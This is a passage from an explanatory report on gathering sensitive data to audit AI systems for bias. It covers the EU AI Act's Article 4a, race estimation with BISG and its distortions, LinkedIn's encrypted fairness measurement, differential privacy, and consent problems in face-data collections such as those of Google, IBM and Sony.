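Both pairs of organisations asked for strict necessity, and the final text requires it. Equinet and ENNHRI also objected to the words "as appropriate" in the draft, which could have let organisations choose among the safeguards. In the final text, all the conditions apply to everyone. EDPB and EDPS wanted the permission for lower-risk systems limited to biases with sufficiently serious effects, and they wanted examples. The extra test in the second paragraph partly provides that limit, though "likely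 to have a negative impact on fundamental rights" could describe a great many biases. The lawmakers' only example is the one about permits and licences.

Equinet and ENNHRI argued that collecting sensitive data to audit a system after development is different from collecting it during development, and that each needs its own justification. They also wanted the permission tied to concrete duties to prevent discrimination, because organisations might otherwise get used to collecting sensitive data without reducing bias. Article 4a, however, treats audits and development alike, and its second paragraph grants the permission without such a duty. An organisation could therefore lawfully find a bias in its system and delete the data when the retention period ends without having corrected anything, unless another law required it to act.

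The European Disability Forum (EDF), which represents disabled people's organisations, was far more critical. Its June 2026 paper, *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal and its proposed changes*, warns that organisations could use disabled people's data without consent, police themselves and turn bias mitigation into "a loophole for unpaid data extraction". The briefing cites Equinet and ENNHRI's warning about normalising large-scale collection, but doesn't mention that the two networks generally endorsed the change.

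EDF is right that Article 4a doesn't require consent. The purpose of the public-interest exception is to allow data to be used without it. People do keep some control. The article doesn't oblige anyone to answer a question about their health. Where an organisation's ordinary legal ground is its own "legitimate interests", the GDPR also lets people object for reasons related to their particular situation, although the organisation can override the objection if it has compelling grounds. People lose the most control when an organisation already holds the data, for instance in sick-leave records, because it doesn't need to ask them.

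The argument for not requiring consent is that testing only volunteers can miss the people a system treats worst. If the people with most reason to distrust an employer all decline, the remaining data may show no gap between groups. Article 4a puts this concern ahead of the individual's right to refuse, but EDF would weigh the two differently.

The complaint about self-policing is also largely correct. An organisation decides for itself whether it meets the conditions and doesn't have to ask or notify a regulator first. Privacy regulators can investigate later, demand the records and impose fines, but they first have to suspect something. Britain's regulator was late to learn of the bias in the police face search. Equality bodies have the expertise to recognise discrimination, but under the amended act they must request documents about high-risk systems through the authorities that supervise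 product safety. Those authorities must respond without undue delay, and equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to ask companies directly.

Article 4a forbids the most obvious kinds of "extraction", such as selling the data or reusing them to develop unrelated products, but it doesn't provide for any payment. Correcting a bias can mean retraining a model, for example on the voices of people with speech impairments. The company must then delete the recordings but keeps the improved model, and the speakers have no claim to a share of what the company earns from it. EDF notes that more than 80 children's rights, family and mental-health organisations and experts had asked lawmakers to exclude children's data. The final article has no such exclusion.

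### Britain and the United States

British law has an older and simpler rule with a similar effect. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment, whether or not AI is involved. They may not use the data for decisions about particular individuals, or where this is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress. Anyone can stop the use of their own data by giving written notice. A right like this would have met part of EDF's objection, though it would have left some gaps in the data.

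The United States has no general federal ban like Article 9, only narrower rules. For example, the Americans with Disabilities Act generally bars employers from asking about disability before they make a job offer, except for voluntary questions that support affirmative action.

Disparate-impact liability has given American employers a reason to test for bias. Under this rule, a practice that looks neutral but screens out a protected group can be illegal unless the employer can justify it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close pending complaints that relied on disparate impact alone, and in December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for programmes that receive federal money. The president can't repeal the statute that makes employers liable,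 so workers can still sue, but they now have less government help in finding evidence. Officials are also less likely to ask employers that haven't tested for bias to do so.

### Testing a recruitment tool for disability bias

Suppose an employer in the EU uses software that scores CVs and a timed online exercise, then passes the highest-scoring applicants to a recruiter. The employer suspects that the software marks down disabled people. Information about disability usually counts as health data, so Article 9 applies. The employer is the deployer of a high-risk system, so it falls under the second paragraph of Article 4a. Rejecting disabled applicants unfairly would be illegal discrimination, so the bias is serious enough to qualify.

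The employer should begin by asking the software's provider for aggregate test results by disability. It can then submit pairs of invented CVs, identical except that one has a two-year gap for illness. If the gap lowers the score, the employer has found a fault without using anyone's health data. It can also check whether the software allows extra time on the timed exercise and works with a screen reader. If it doesn't, the employer will know without statistics that this will hurt applicants who need them.

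Suppose these checks find nothing, but disabled applicants keep complaining. The employer then has a good case that other data won't be enough. It expects 3,000 applicants over the year, of whom about 240 are disabled. If the software passes 30% of them and 40% of the others, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 0.2% of the time. If only half of the disabled applicants disclose their disability, the figure rises to about 3.5%, assuming they fare the same as those who don't. The test would still be informative, so the employer can leave the question optional even though Article 4a doesn't require consent.

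The employer should ask only whether applicants are disabled, not what kind of disability they have. Among 12 deaf applicants, a ten-point gap amounts to about one person, which no test could tell from chance. The employer couldn't use the more detailed answer, so it would be hard to claim that collecting it is strictly necessary. But the yes-or-no question can miss bias against people with one kind of disability. If the software rejected all 12 deaf applicants and treated everyone else equally, the gap between disabled and other applicants would be only about two points. To find that kind of fault, the employer would need deaf testers to try the software.

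The employer may already hold requests for adjustments, such as extra time in the exercise. Reusing them would avoid another form, but a new question with a clear explanation is fairer, because applicants made those requests to get help. It also gives better data, because many disabled people don't request adjustments.

The employer should collect the answers on a form separate from the application, with codes in place of names, and send them to two named analysts. Recruiters must not see them. To justify using the data, the employer should record the results of the earlier checks and the sample-size calculation. It should also set a date for deleting the answers, shortly after the analysis ends.

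If the analysis shows a gap, the employer can tell the provider that the software passes 30% of disabled applicants and 40% of others, but the ban on transfers prevents it from sending the individual records that might show why. If the provider needs records to retrain the software, it has to collect its own, from other disabled people. Meanwhile the employer can drop the timed exercise, or have a recruiter read every application that the software rejects. Once a change has closed the gap, the employer must delete the answers. To check the following year whether the gap has returned, it will have to ask that year's applicants.

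## Asking for, estimating and protecting group membership

To compare results between groups, a team has to ask people which group they belong to or estimate it. Asking lets people describe themselves but leaves out everyone who declines. Estimating from facts such as surname and address covers nearly everyone but can hide a gap between groups or exaggerate one. Either way, the team then holds sensitive data that it has to protect.

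### Who answers and who declines

LinkedIn invites its US members to state their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, a paper by company researchers on how LinkedIn tests its software for bias, reports that only about 6% have done so. Those who answered were more likely than typical members to hold senior roles. About 35% of White respondents and 33% of Black respondents held such roles, compared with 23% and 22% in a random sample of US members whose race LinkedIn estimated.

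Low response is most harmful when the people a system serves badly are also the least likely to answer. Suppose a service works for 70% of the 1,000 users in a minority group and for 80% of everyone else. If 10% of satisfied group members state their ethnicity but only 5% of dissatisfied ones do, the team hears from 70 satisfied members and 15 dissatisfied ones. The service then seems to work for 82% of the group, slightly better than for other users. A larger survey wouldn't help, because the same response rates would still produce 82%.

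LinkedIn tried to correct statistically for differences between members who had answered and those who hadn't. The corrected results showed the direction of bias correctly, but the researchers had trouble estimating the size of the gaps, and every AI system would have needed its own correction.

Interviews with people in Britain suggest why some decline to state their ethnicity. *Minoritised Ethnic People's Security and Privacy Concerns and Responses* analyses 44 interviews about online health, housing and energy services. The researchers chose these from 101 because the interviewees had talked about privacy or security in some depth, so the study shows people's reasons better than it shows how common those reasons are. Some chose "prefer not to say" whenever they could. One person answered "Black other" to be "purposefully vague". Another, born in Britain, put "British" before "Pakistani"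 because they believed the word "Pakistani" lowered their chances. Someone else had avoided giving their full surname. People also worried that leaving the question blank would make them look as if they had something to hide.

A blank answer makes the test sample smaller, while a vague one can move someone into a different group. A missing surname also undermines the main method of estimating ethnicity without asking. Even people who want to answer accurately may find no category that fits. One Gujarati Muslim reluctantly ticked "Indian" and wrote a fuller description in the "other" box, but expected officials to count "another Indian" while the Gujarati Muslim community stayed underrepresented.

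Some interviewees shared information despite their doubts. One, whom police had stopped more than 40 times, hesitated over the study's consent form but signed it "for the greater good". Another pointed out that ethnicity data had shown higher COVID-19 death rates in some minority groups in England. But a third dismissed such questions as "a tick-box exercise" that wouldn't change how anyone was treated.

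Willingness to share demographic data also depends on who is asking. Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, reviewed the options in *Enabling responsible access to demographic data to make AI systems fairer* (2023). In its 2022 survey, 65% of respondents said they would be comfortable giving the government this data to check whether services were fair. Respondents were most reluctant to give it to big technology and social media companies. In separate research for the centre, 65% were comfortable with a third party holding the data, and the preferred third party was a consumer-rights organisation. In 2023 the centre knew of no organisation in Britain that offered this service. These figures describe the general public, and the centre warned that people from groups with a history of discrimination may be less willing.

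### What job seekers weigh before sharing data

He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026) studied this in more detail in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*. They asked job seekers about tests of hiring software that use multi-party computation, a way for several parties to calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. In the version they describe, a trusted third party codes a job seeker's answer as a number $x$ and picks a random number $r$. It keeps $x + r$ and sends $x - r$ to the employer. If the code is 3 and the random number is 58, the two shares are 61 and −55. Neither share alone reveals the answer, but their average is 3, and the software can calculate group results from both shares without displaying anyone's code. The third party handles the original answer, so people have to trust it to delete the answer afterward.

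The researchers surveyed 833 job seekers in European countries covered by the GDPR, recruited through the online panel Prolific. Because the first respondents were mostly White, the researchers sought another 300 who were not. After removing people who rushed or failed an attention check, they analysed 795 responses, including 480 from White people, 120 from Asian people and 119 from Black people. Each respondent was shown five pairs of designs for a test, and could choose one design from each pair or reject both. The designs differed in seven features, such as the payment and where the data would be stored. Respondents then ranked the seven features directly.

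When asked to rank the factors, people put the method of protecting their data first and payment last. But payment had the most influence on their choices (24%), followed by where the data was stored (20%) and the fairness goal (19%), while the protection method accounted for 15%.

Black respondents gave more weight than White respondents, and women and non-binary respondents more than men, to whether the data would be used only to check the hiring software or also to develop it. Data use carried only 5% of the weight on average, the least of the seven features, so it was not their main concern. The difference also didn't appear when respondents ranked the features directly, and only eight respondents were non-binary.

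Non-white respondents were more willing than White respondents to accept weaker protection. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated basic anonymisation and encryption at 80, compared with 74 among White respondents, and storage by a commercial company at 61, compared with 54. He and colleagues suggest that people from disadvantaged groups tend to put fairness ahead of privacy. People who expect discrimination may also feel unable to turn down a test that might expose it. Their answers wouldn't justify giving them less protection in either case. The survey probably missed many of the people most likely to refuse, because everyone in it had joined a panel that pays for personal information. The choices it offered were also hypothetical.

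Respondents were more willing when the test used more data. They rated a test that used only demographic data at 67, and one that also used their qualifications and the hiring decisions at 75. They also preferred a test that would help develop the software to one that would only evaluate it. He and colleagues think respondents could see more clearly what their data would achieve in the tests they preferred. That explanation fits the interviewee's complaint about box-ticking. An employer that asks only for ethnicity and promises no action may therefore get fewer answers than one that asks for more and explains what it will change.

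### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Sometimes the law prevents a company from asking about group membership. *Awareness in Practice* (Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed, 2020) describes a contradiction in American lending rules. Mortgage lenders must record applicants' race, but other lenders generally may not unless they are testing themselves for discrimination and applicants answer voluntarily. Anyone who wants to check car loans for racial bias therefore usually has to estimate the borrowers' race.

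The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Health researchers developed it, and American financial regulators later adopted it. It estimates the probability $p_r$ that a person belongs to group $r$:

$$p_r = \frac{a_r\,b_r}{\sum_{j} a_j\,b_j}$$

Here $a_r$ is the share of people with the person's surname who belong to the group, and $b_r$ is the share of the group's members who live in the person's area. Both come from census tables. The denominator sums this product over all groups, so the probabilities add up to one.

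In a hypothetical example, 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black, and an area is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's White people and 6 in 10,000 of its Black people. For a resident with that surname, multiplying the surname and area figures gives 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006 for White and 0.4 × 0.0006 = 0.00024 for Black. The estimated probability that the resident is Black is 0.00024 / (0.00006 + 0.00024), or 80%, compared with 40% based on the surname alone.

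The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surnames are unrelated to where people live. This is often untrue, since relatives who share a surname may live near each other. LinkedIn compared estimates from several versions of the method with its members' own answers. Adding first names barely helped. Leaving out addresses made the estimates slightly better overall but worse for smaller groups.

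An analyst can use the probabilities to label each person with a single group, either the most likely one or one whose probability passes a threshold. Alternatively, the analyst can use the probabilities as weights when calculating each group's average, so that the resident in the example counts as 0.8 of a Black person and 0.2 of a White person.

### How estimates hide or exaggerate a gap

Weighting can hide most of a real gap, even though it looks more careful than labelling. Suppose group A makes up 80% of one area and 20% of a second area of equal size, and everyone else belongs to group B. In both areas, a lender approves 40% of applicants from A and 60% from B. An analyst who knows only each applicant's area gives every applicant in the first area an 80% probability of belonging to A.

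The overall approval rate is 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 44% in the first area and 56% in the second. Weighting these rates by the probabilities gives

$$\text{A: } 0.8 \times 44\% + 0.2 \times 56\% = 46.4\% \qquad \text{B: } 0.2 \times 44\% + 0.8 \times 56\% = 53.6\%$$

The estimated gap is 7.2 percentage points, but the true gap is 20. Members of both groups live in each area, so the two areas differ by only 12 points. The weights then mix the areas, which reduces the gap from 12 points to 7.2.

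Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out the size of this error. In a large sample, the weighted estimate for group $u$ differs from the true rate by

$$-\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbb{1}[A=u],\,Y \mid Z)\right]}{P(A=u)}$$

where $A$ is a person's group, $Y$ is the outcome and $Z$ is the information behind the estimate, in this case the area. The covariance measures whether members of the group do better or worse than other people with the same $Z$. In the example it is 0.8 × 0.2 × (−0.2) = −0.032 in both areas. Dividing by group A's half of the population and changing the sign gives an error of +6.4 points, which is the difference between 40% and 46.4%.

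The error therefore depends on how the lender treats neighbours from different groups. If people in the same area have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, weighting is accurate. If the disadvantaged group is less likely to get a loan than its neighbours, weighting understates the gap. If it is more likely to get one than its neighbours but mostly lives in areas with low approval rates, weighting overstates the gap. The two cases in the table that involve place come from Chen and colleagues, and in them each group makes up 70% of one neighbourhood and 30% of the other.

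| What decides approval | True gap | Gap from weighting | Gap from labelling everyone with their area's main group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group alone | 20 points | 7.2 points | 12 points |
| Place alone | 40 points | 40 points | 100 points |
| Place, but the disadvantaged group does better than its neighbours | 10 points | 18.4 points | 46 points |

Labelling can greatly exaggerate a gap. When the lender decides by neighbourhood alone, it approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one. Labelling counts the 30 successful applicants from the disadvantaged group as members of the advantaged one, and counts rejected applicants from the advantaged group in the poorer neighbourhood as members of the disadvantaged one. Chen and colleagues also tried both methods on real mortgage applications, using location to estimate race. Labelling generally overstated the gap, by an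 amount that depended heavily on the threshold, while weighting tended to understate it.

Weighting is least reliable when a lender treats neighbours differently according to their group, which is a problem for anyone looking for discrimination. The analyst can't tell from the estimates alone whether the lender is doing this. Approval rates of 44% and 56% in the two areas would also be possible if B's overall approval rate were 52 points above A's, or 28 points below it. To narrow that range, the analyst needs better information, such as some applicants' own statements of their group. Estimating can greatly reduce the number of people a team has to ask, but the team still has to ask some.

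### A check against 1.85 million voters

In North Carolina, people can state their race when they register to vote, so researchers can check the estimates. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) used the records of 1.85 million voters and a version of the method that also takes account of first names to label each voter with the most likely group.

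In 81% of cases, the labels matched what voters had reported, but accuracy varied by group. The method correctly labelled 91% of White voters but only 65% of Black voters. It labelled nearly a third of Black voters, about 140,000 people, as White. It was right for 13% of voters outside the four main categories.

The researchers then ran a regression audit, which estimates how much more one group pays than another and can allow for factors such as age. They assigned each voter the average car-insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and sex in the same ZIP code. Based on the race or ethnicity voters reported, Black voters faced premiums about $2.66 a month higher than White voters. With the estimated labels, that gap rose to $3.42. The gap fell slightly for Hispanic voters, from $3.55 to $3.32, and for Asian voters, from $2.04 to $1.77.

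Mislabelling has two opposing effects on the estimated gaps. First, it mixes the groups, which shrinks the gaps. The people labelled Black included about 82,000 White voters, and the people labelled White included the 140,000 Black voters. If every voter had faced the average premium for their true group, this mixing alone would have cut the gap for Black voters to $1.71. But the errors also depend on where people live. The method tends to assign people to the predominant group in their area, so it more often misses Black voters in mostly White areas, where premiums are lower. Those it does label Black live disproportionately in areas with higher premiums, which widened the estimated gap by more than the mixing shrank it.

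Even after adjusting for age, sex and each area's income, poverty and unemployment, the audit overstated the gap for Black voters by about 31%. The researchers couldn't use this data to test how well the method detects an insurer that charges neighbours differently by race, because they had given everyone of the same age group and sex in a ZIP code the same premium.

Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have considered allowing companies to use estimated race in their tests for discrimination. Xin and colleagues advise treating the results as a diagnostic sign and not as a definitive measure. A small estimated gap between racial groups is poor evidence that a company treats people equally, and a large one may partly reflect where people live. In either case, a sensible next step would be to ask a sample of customers their race, directly or through a trusted third party.

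### How LinkedIn matches data without revealing it

LinkedIn combines estimates of members' race with members' own answers in a system that keeps race data apart from the results of its software. A testing team holds the race data, while a product team runs the software and knows how it treated each member. The system is meant to calculate an average for each group without either team seeing a member's identity, race data and result together.

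1. The testing team randomly alters some of the members' survey answers, in a way explained below. It estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes, and combines the estimates with the altered answers. It also blurs the highest probabilities, because a near-certain entry could reveal that a member had answered the survey.
2. The testing team encrypts the member IDs with one key and the race probabilities with another. It sends both to the product team and deletes its readable copy.
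3. The product team encrypts those IDs a second time, shuffles the rows and sends them back. It also sends its own table, in which it has encrypted the member IDs and the results.
4. The testing team adds its own encryption to the IDs in the product team's table. The order of the two encryptions doesn't matter, just as multiplying by 3 and then 5 gives the same answer as multiplying by 5 and then 3. A member who appears in both tables therefore now has the same scrambled ID in each. The team matches the rows and deletes the IDs.
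5. The testing team decrypts the race probabilities, which it can no longer link to IDs. It multiplies each encrypted result by the probabilities and adds up the products. The encryption allows this arithmetic, although the team can't read the results.
6. The product team decrypts only the totals and divides them to get each group's average. The teams delete their keys once they no longer need them.

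The average for group $j$ is the weighted estimate described earlier:

$$\mu_j = \frac{\sum_i p_{ij}v_i}{\sum_i p_{ij}}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that member $i$ belongs to the group and $v_i$ is that member's result. Before sending the two totals, the testing team multiplies both by the same secret number. The secret number cancels out in the division, so the product team learns the average but not the totals behind it.

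This protects members if one team is careless or an intruder steals a file. It protects them less against LinkedIn itself, because both teams work for the company, which could change the procedure.

*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* reports tests of two working products. In the test of a product that ranks members, LinkedIn combined Black, Hispanic and Native American members into a single category and found no sign that the product ranked them unfairly in the top six positions. In the test of a product that recommends items to members, the quality of the recommendations didn't differ significantly between six racial groups.

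These results are mildly reassuring at best. Weighting can understate a gap, and the researchers acknowledge that members whose names and addresses fit several groups push any measured difference towards zero. The researchers' margins of error also leave out uncertainty in the race estimates. LinkedIn reports a disparity only when the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap. For two equally precise estimates, this requires a gap about 1.4 times as large as a standard significance test would.

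Airbnb and Meta both use outside organisations to handle data on race. Airbnb had an outside partner record users' apparent race, and made individual records harder to single out by ensuring that several people shared the same identifying details. Meta estimates race with BISG to check how it delivers advertisements. Outside organisations hold parts of the data and return encrypted calculations, and Meta adds random noise to the totals. Using outside organisations makes it harder for one company to misuse the data on its own, but it also means people have to trust more organisations.

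### Differential privacy and randomised response

Encryption hides data during a calculation, but the published result can still reveal something about a person. If someone learns a group's total both with and without one member, subtraction gives that member's value. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn in this way. A procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's data and any set of possible results $S$,

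$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

One person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy and more noise. At $\varepsilon = 2$ the factor is about 7.4.

LinkedIn applies this rule to each survey answer separately, before anyone adds the answers up. This is local differential privacy, and the method is randomised response. With $k$ categories, the procedure keeps a true answer with probability

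$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon} + k - 1}$$

and otherwise replaces it with one of the other categories at random. With six categories and $\varepsilon = 2$, it keeps a true answer with probability 7.39 / 12.39 = 0.596 and switches to each of the other five with probability 0.081. Someone who sees the recorded answer can't be sure that it is the real one.

An analyst who knows these probabilities can still estimate each group's size. If a share $\lambda$ of the recorded answers names a certain group, the estimate of its true share is

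$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{\lambda - 0.081}{0.596 - 0.081}$$

Altering answers to protect group membership widens the margin of error, especially for small groups. The table shows 95% margins, in percentage points, for 10,000 answers. LinkedIn uses $\varepsilon = 4.5$, which alters about 5% of answers.

| Group's true share | Unaltered answers | ε = 4.5 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | ±0.27 | ±0.35 | ±1.09 |
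| 60% | ±0.96 | ±1.03 | ±1.85 |

At $\varepsilon = 2$ the margin grows about fourfold for the small group and about twofold for the large one, because false answers outnumber true ones in the small group. About 119 of its 200 members keep their true answer, while about 791 people from other groups receive its label by chance. Only 13% of the people recorded as members belong to it, compared with 92% for the group that makes up 60% of the total.

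A member of the small group is therefore better protected than a member of the large one, but it is harder to find out how a system treats the small group. If a service worked for 50% of the small group and 60% of everyone else, a direct comparison of the recorded groups would show a gap of about 1.2 points instead of 10. The analyst can correct for the false answers on average, but the margin of error stays wide. Restoring the original precision for the group's share would take about 16 times as many answers, which brings back the burden of recruitment that makes small groups hard to measure.

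At LinkedIn's setting, about 65% of the people recorded in the small group would actually belong to it. The company's researchers concede that $\varepsilon = 4.5$ would be weak protection by itself, and they rely on encryption and deletion for most of the remaining protection. Repeated tests can weaken it further. If the company alters the same answer independently for two tests, the combined $\varepsilon$ is 9 in the worst case.

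Adding noise to totals, as Meta does, is far more accurate than altering individual answers. At $\varepsilon = 2$, it would typically shift a count of 200 people by one or two, whereas altering answers typically produces an error of more than 50. But someone has to calculate the true total before adding the noise, so this method suits a small group that has found someone it trusts to do that. Altering individual answers suits people who don't trust the organisation collecting their answers.

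### What encryption leaves unsolved

Members who ignore LinkedIn's survey still end up in its tests, because the company can estimate their race. Bogen and colleagues report that when an American mortgage applicant declines to state their race, the lender may record a guess based on their appearance and surname. LinkedIn's estimate is a temporary, encrypted probability, which exposes a person much less than a recorded guess, but in both cases people who decline to answer are still included in the data.

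The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation recommends estimating group membership only in limited circumstances, such as when the results identify no individual or when no realistic better option exists. It also warns that estimated traits will probably count as sensitive data under British law. A company could let people opt out of estimation, though this would bring back the problem of missing answers. The company could still check, without knowing anyone's group, whether people who opt out get worse results than other users.

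Encryption can't correct bad categories either. LinkedIn's six categories come from a 1997 US federal standard that had no category for people of Middle Eastern or North African descent. The government added one in 2024, and federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt it. Until LinkedIn's data include that category, its tests can't show whether the software treats those members worse. The company's researchers doubt they could easily use the method in the European Union, where countries record ethnicity in different ways and religion, migration or Roma descent may matter more than the American categories.

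Encryption also makes mistakes harder to find, because nobody can inspect the individual calculations. LinkedIn had to check its most complex measure on invented data for which it already knew the right answer. Its researchers estimated that testing costs at least ten times as much as it would in a comparable system without encryption between teams. Few small organisations could afford that. LinkedIn also sets a minimum size for the populations it tests, so that nobody can work out an individual's data. This protects members of very small groups but can leave them without a result.

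Finally, encryption doesn't control how the result is used, and an estimate accurate enough to reveal a pattern may not be accurate enough to decide which individuals deserve compensation. In 2013 American authorities found that the car lender Ally had overcharged more than 230,000 minority borrowers. The company had no record of their race, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG to decide who should share in an $80 million settlement. Some White borrowers received cheques, and minority borrowers whose names and addresses resembled those of White people could presumably have missed out.

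The people in the data may never hear of a gap. When American lenders outside the mortgage market test themselves, they must look for the cause of any likely violation, but government investigators usually can't demand the results. Mortgage data, by contrast, are public. In the early 1990s, community groups used newly published figures on race to pressure banks, and lending to minority communities rose significantly. Bogen and colleagues caution that the figures may partly reflect a change already under way.

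## Gathering more faces, voices and texts from under-represented people

When a system works badly for a group, a common remedy is to train it on more examples from that group. People give up more by supplying these examples than by answering a question about their ethnicity. A face or recorded voice can identify its owner, who can't replace it. A team can delete a group label after a test, but deleting a training file doesn't remove what the system has already learned from it. Outsiders can sometimes work out from a finished model whose records were used to train it.

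More training data can reduce some biases but not others. Xiang (2022), in *Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"*, contrasts image systems with software that predicts reoffending from arrest records. Those records partly reflect policing, so adding more of them wouldn't remove the bias. More examples can help image systems, which often fail on kinds of faces that were rare in their training data. These systems also need a great many pictures. Apple used more than a billion to train Face ID, which unlocks its phones.

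### Two collections that went wrong

In July 2019, technology news sites reported that people working for Google were offering passers-by a $5 gift card for a scan of their face. That October, the New York Daily News published former workers' accounts of how teams had obtained the scans. According to the summary in Vice's *Google Is Investigating Why It Trained Facial Recognition on Dark-Skinned Homeless People*, teams had approached homeless people in Atlanta, students, and people attending the BET Awards in Los Angeles, and had lied to them about what they were taking part in. The scans were meant for face recognition on Google's Pixel phones. Contractors allegedly had daily quotas and orders to prioritise people with dark skin, according to Route Fifty's *How an Attempt at Correcting Bias in Tech Goes Wrong* (2019). One former contractor said the teams were told to seek out homeless people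 because they would be the least likely to talk to journalists, as Wong (2019) reports in *Randstad allegedly instructs workers to target people of color*.

It's unclear who gave that order. The staffing firm Randstad employed the contractors, and Wong reports that Google managers directed them towards people with darker skin. But according to DiversityInc, a Daily News source said no Google manager was present when Randstad told the contractors to target Black homeless people. Google said it wanted the technology to work across skin tones and face shapes, and that it stopped the research when the story came out.

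Most of this account comes from anonymous former workers. If they are right, better pay wouldn't have solved the problem. People given a $50 gift card would still have been scanned under false pretences, and still have been chosen because nobody expected them to complain.

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of nearly a million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr with descriptions of the people in them. IBM promoted it as a way to reduce bias in face recognition, but hadn't obtained express consent from the photographers or their subjects, as Price (2019) reports in *Millions of Flickr Photos Were Scraped to Train Facial Recognition Software*. Collecting images this way was common. The law professor Jason Schultz told NBC News that "researchers often just grab whatever images are available in the wild" (quoted in Biometric Update's *Report questions ethics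 of image collection for AI facial biometric training datasets*).

The pictures had Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. But those licences deal with copyright, which usually belongs to the photographer, and don't show that the person in the picture agreed to anything. Many photographers hadn't imagined this use, according to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019). IBM replied that the project was for research, not commercial purposes.

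Because IBM had no data on race, its researchers instead calculated skin colour and took detailed measurements of the heads and faces of people who didn't know they were in the dataset. A photographer led a class action against the company, according to *IBM Diversity in Faces*, a page on the website Exposing.ai, and people also sued Microsoft, Amazon and Google over the same dataset.

### Being seen and being mis-seen

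Xiang, who heads AI ethics at Sony, sees a conflict between two reasonable wishes, not to be "seen" and not to be "mis-seen." People are "seen" when developers collect and process their images to build a system, and "mis-seen" when the finished system works badly for them, for example by missing their face or confusing them with someone else. A system trained on few faces like theirs is more likely to make such mistakes.

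An AI system can still harm people who stay out of its training data. In 2019, police in the United States arrested Nijeer Parks, a Black man, after facial recognition software misidentified him. He spent ten days in jail and paid nearly $5,000 for his defence before the case was dismissed for lack of evidence.

Smaller failures can also add up. Xiang imagines a day on which someone's phone won't unlock, a ticket gate and a café's payment system don't recognise them, a guard doubts that they work in their own office, and the lights go out because the building detects nobody inside. Most of this would be legal in the United States, where discrimination law mainly covers areas such as jobs, housing and credit. But using faces without consent can be expensive. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under an Illinois law on biometric data. Companies therefore have a stronger legal reason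 to avoid collecting face data than to prevent these failures.

Xiang usefully distinguishes between developing a system and deploying it. Police can't find a person using only an anonymous face in a training set. They need a reference set, such as custody photographs, that links faces to names or other information. Xiang considers relaxing the consent rules for development while keeping them for deployment, but acknowledges that people would then lose control over which technologies their faces help to build.

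Xiang's distinction also protects the person in the training set but not the rest of the group. A Black volunteer whose photograph never leaves the laboratory may still help police cameras recognise other Black people. Xiang's article sets aside the question of which uses to permit, but many volunteers would want an answer before contributing a photograph.

### What a face-recognition audit can do to its subjects

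Testing can cause some of the same harm as training. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) built a test set of the usual kind and examined its ethical problems. The set covered 80 celebrities, with 20 each of darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The researchers ran 20 pictures of each person through face-analysis software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai.

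Earlier audits had publicly criticised Microsoft and Amazon for how their software classified gender. On that task, their gaps between the best-served and worst-served groups were now only 0.25 and 0.5 percentage points. Clarifai, which those audits hadn't covered, had a gap of 19 points. But Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of about 29 points in estimating age, and both did worst on darker-skinned women. The companies may have fixed only what auditors had measured. If so, people who contribute their faces to one test can't assume that other functions will improve.

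The celebrity pictures came from a collection in which 82% of the images showed White people and 7% showed Black people. The test set drew equally on both groups. Raji and colleagues say a Black person's image was twice as likely to be selected as a White person's, though their counts for the whole collection imply a ratio closer to eleven. None of the celebrities had agreed to be in a face-recognition test. The researchers couldn't realistically reach them, and an opt-out would be of little use to people who didn't know they were included.

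An audit can also make a questionable task look respectable. Software that sorts faces into "male" and "female" can harm transgender and non-binary people even when its error rates are equal across skin tones. Publicity from an audit can also make later audits harder. After one such study, the company Kairos put its software behind an expensive paywall, although business customers might still have been using it. Raji and colleagues conclude that a bad result can justify stopping a system, but that doing well in an audit isn't enough to justify using one.

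### Sony's consent-based collection

Developers who want to test for bias without scraped pictures have had few options. Some have decided not to test at all, according to Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE*. Sony AI's alternative is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) describe in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. About 45% of the images come from Africa and 41% from Asia and Oceania.

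Sony hired data companies to recruit people online. The companies had to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time involved, and the median payment to people in the pictures was 12 times that minimum. Sony banned bonuses for recruiting friends and told the companies not to help people sign up, because helpers might rush them past the consent form.

According to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), the invitation had to state the pay range, explain that the pictures would be public, and warn that someone might misuse them, for example to make deepfakes. People described their own ancestry, pronouns and skin tone. Questions about disability and pregnancy were optional, and Sony publishes those answers only as totals.

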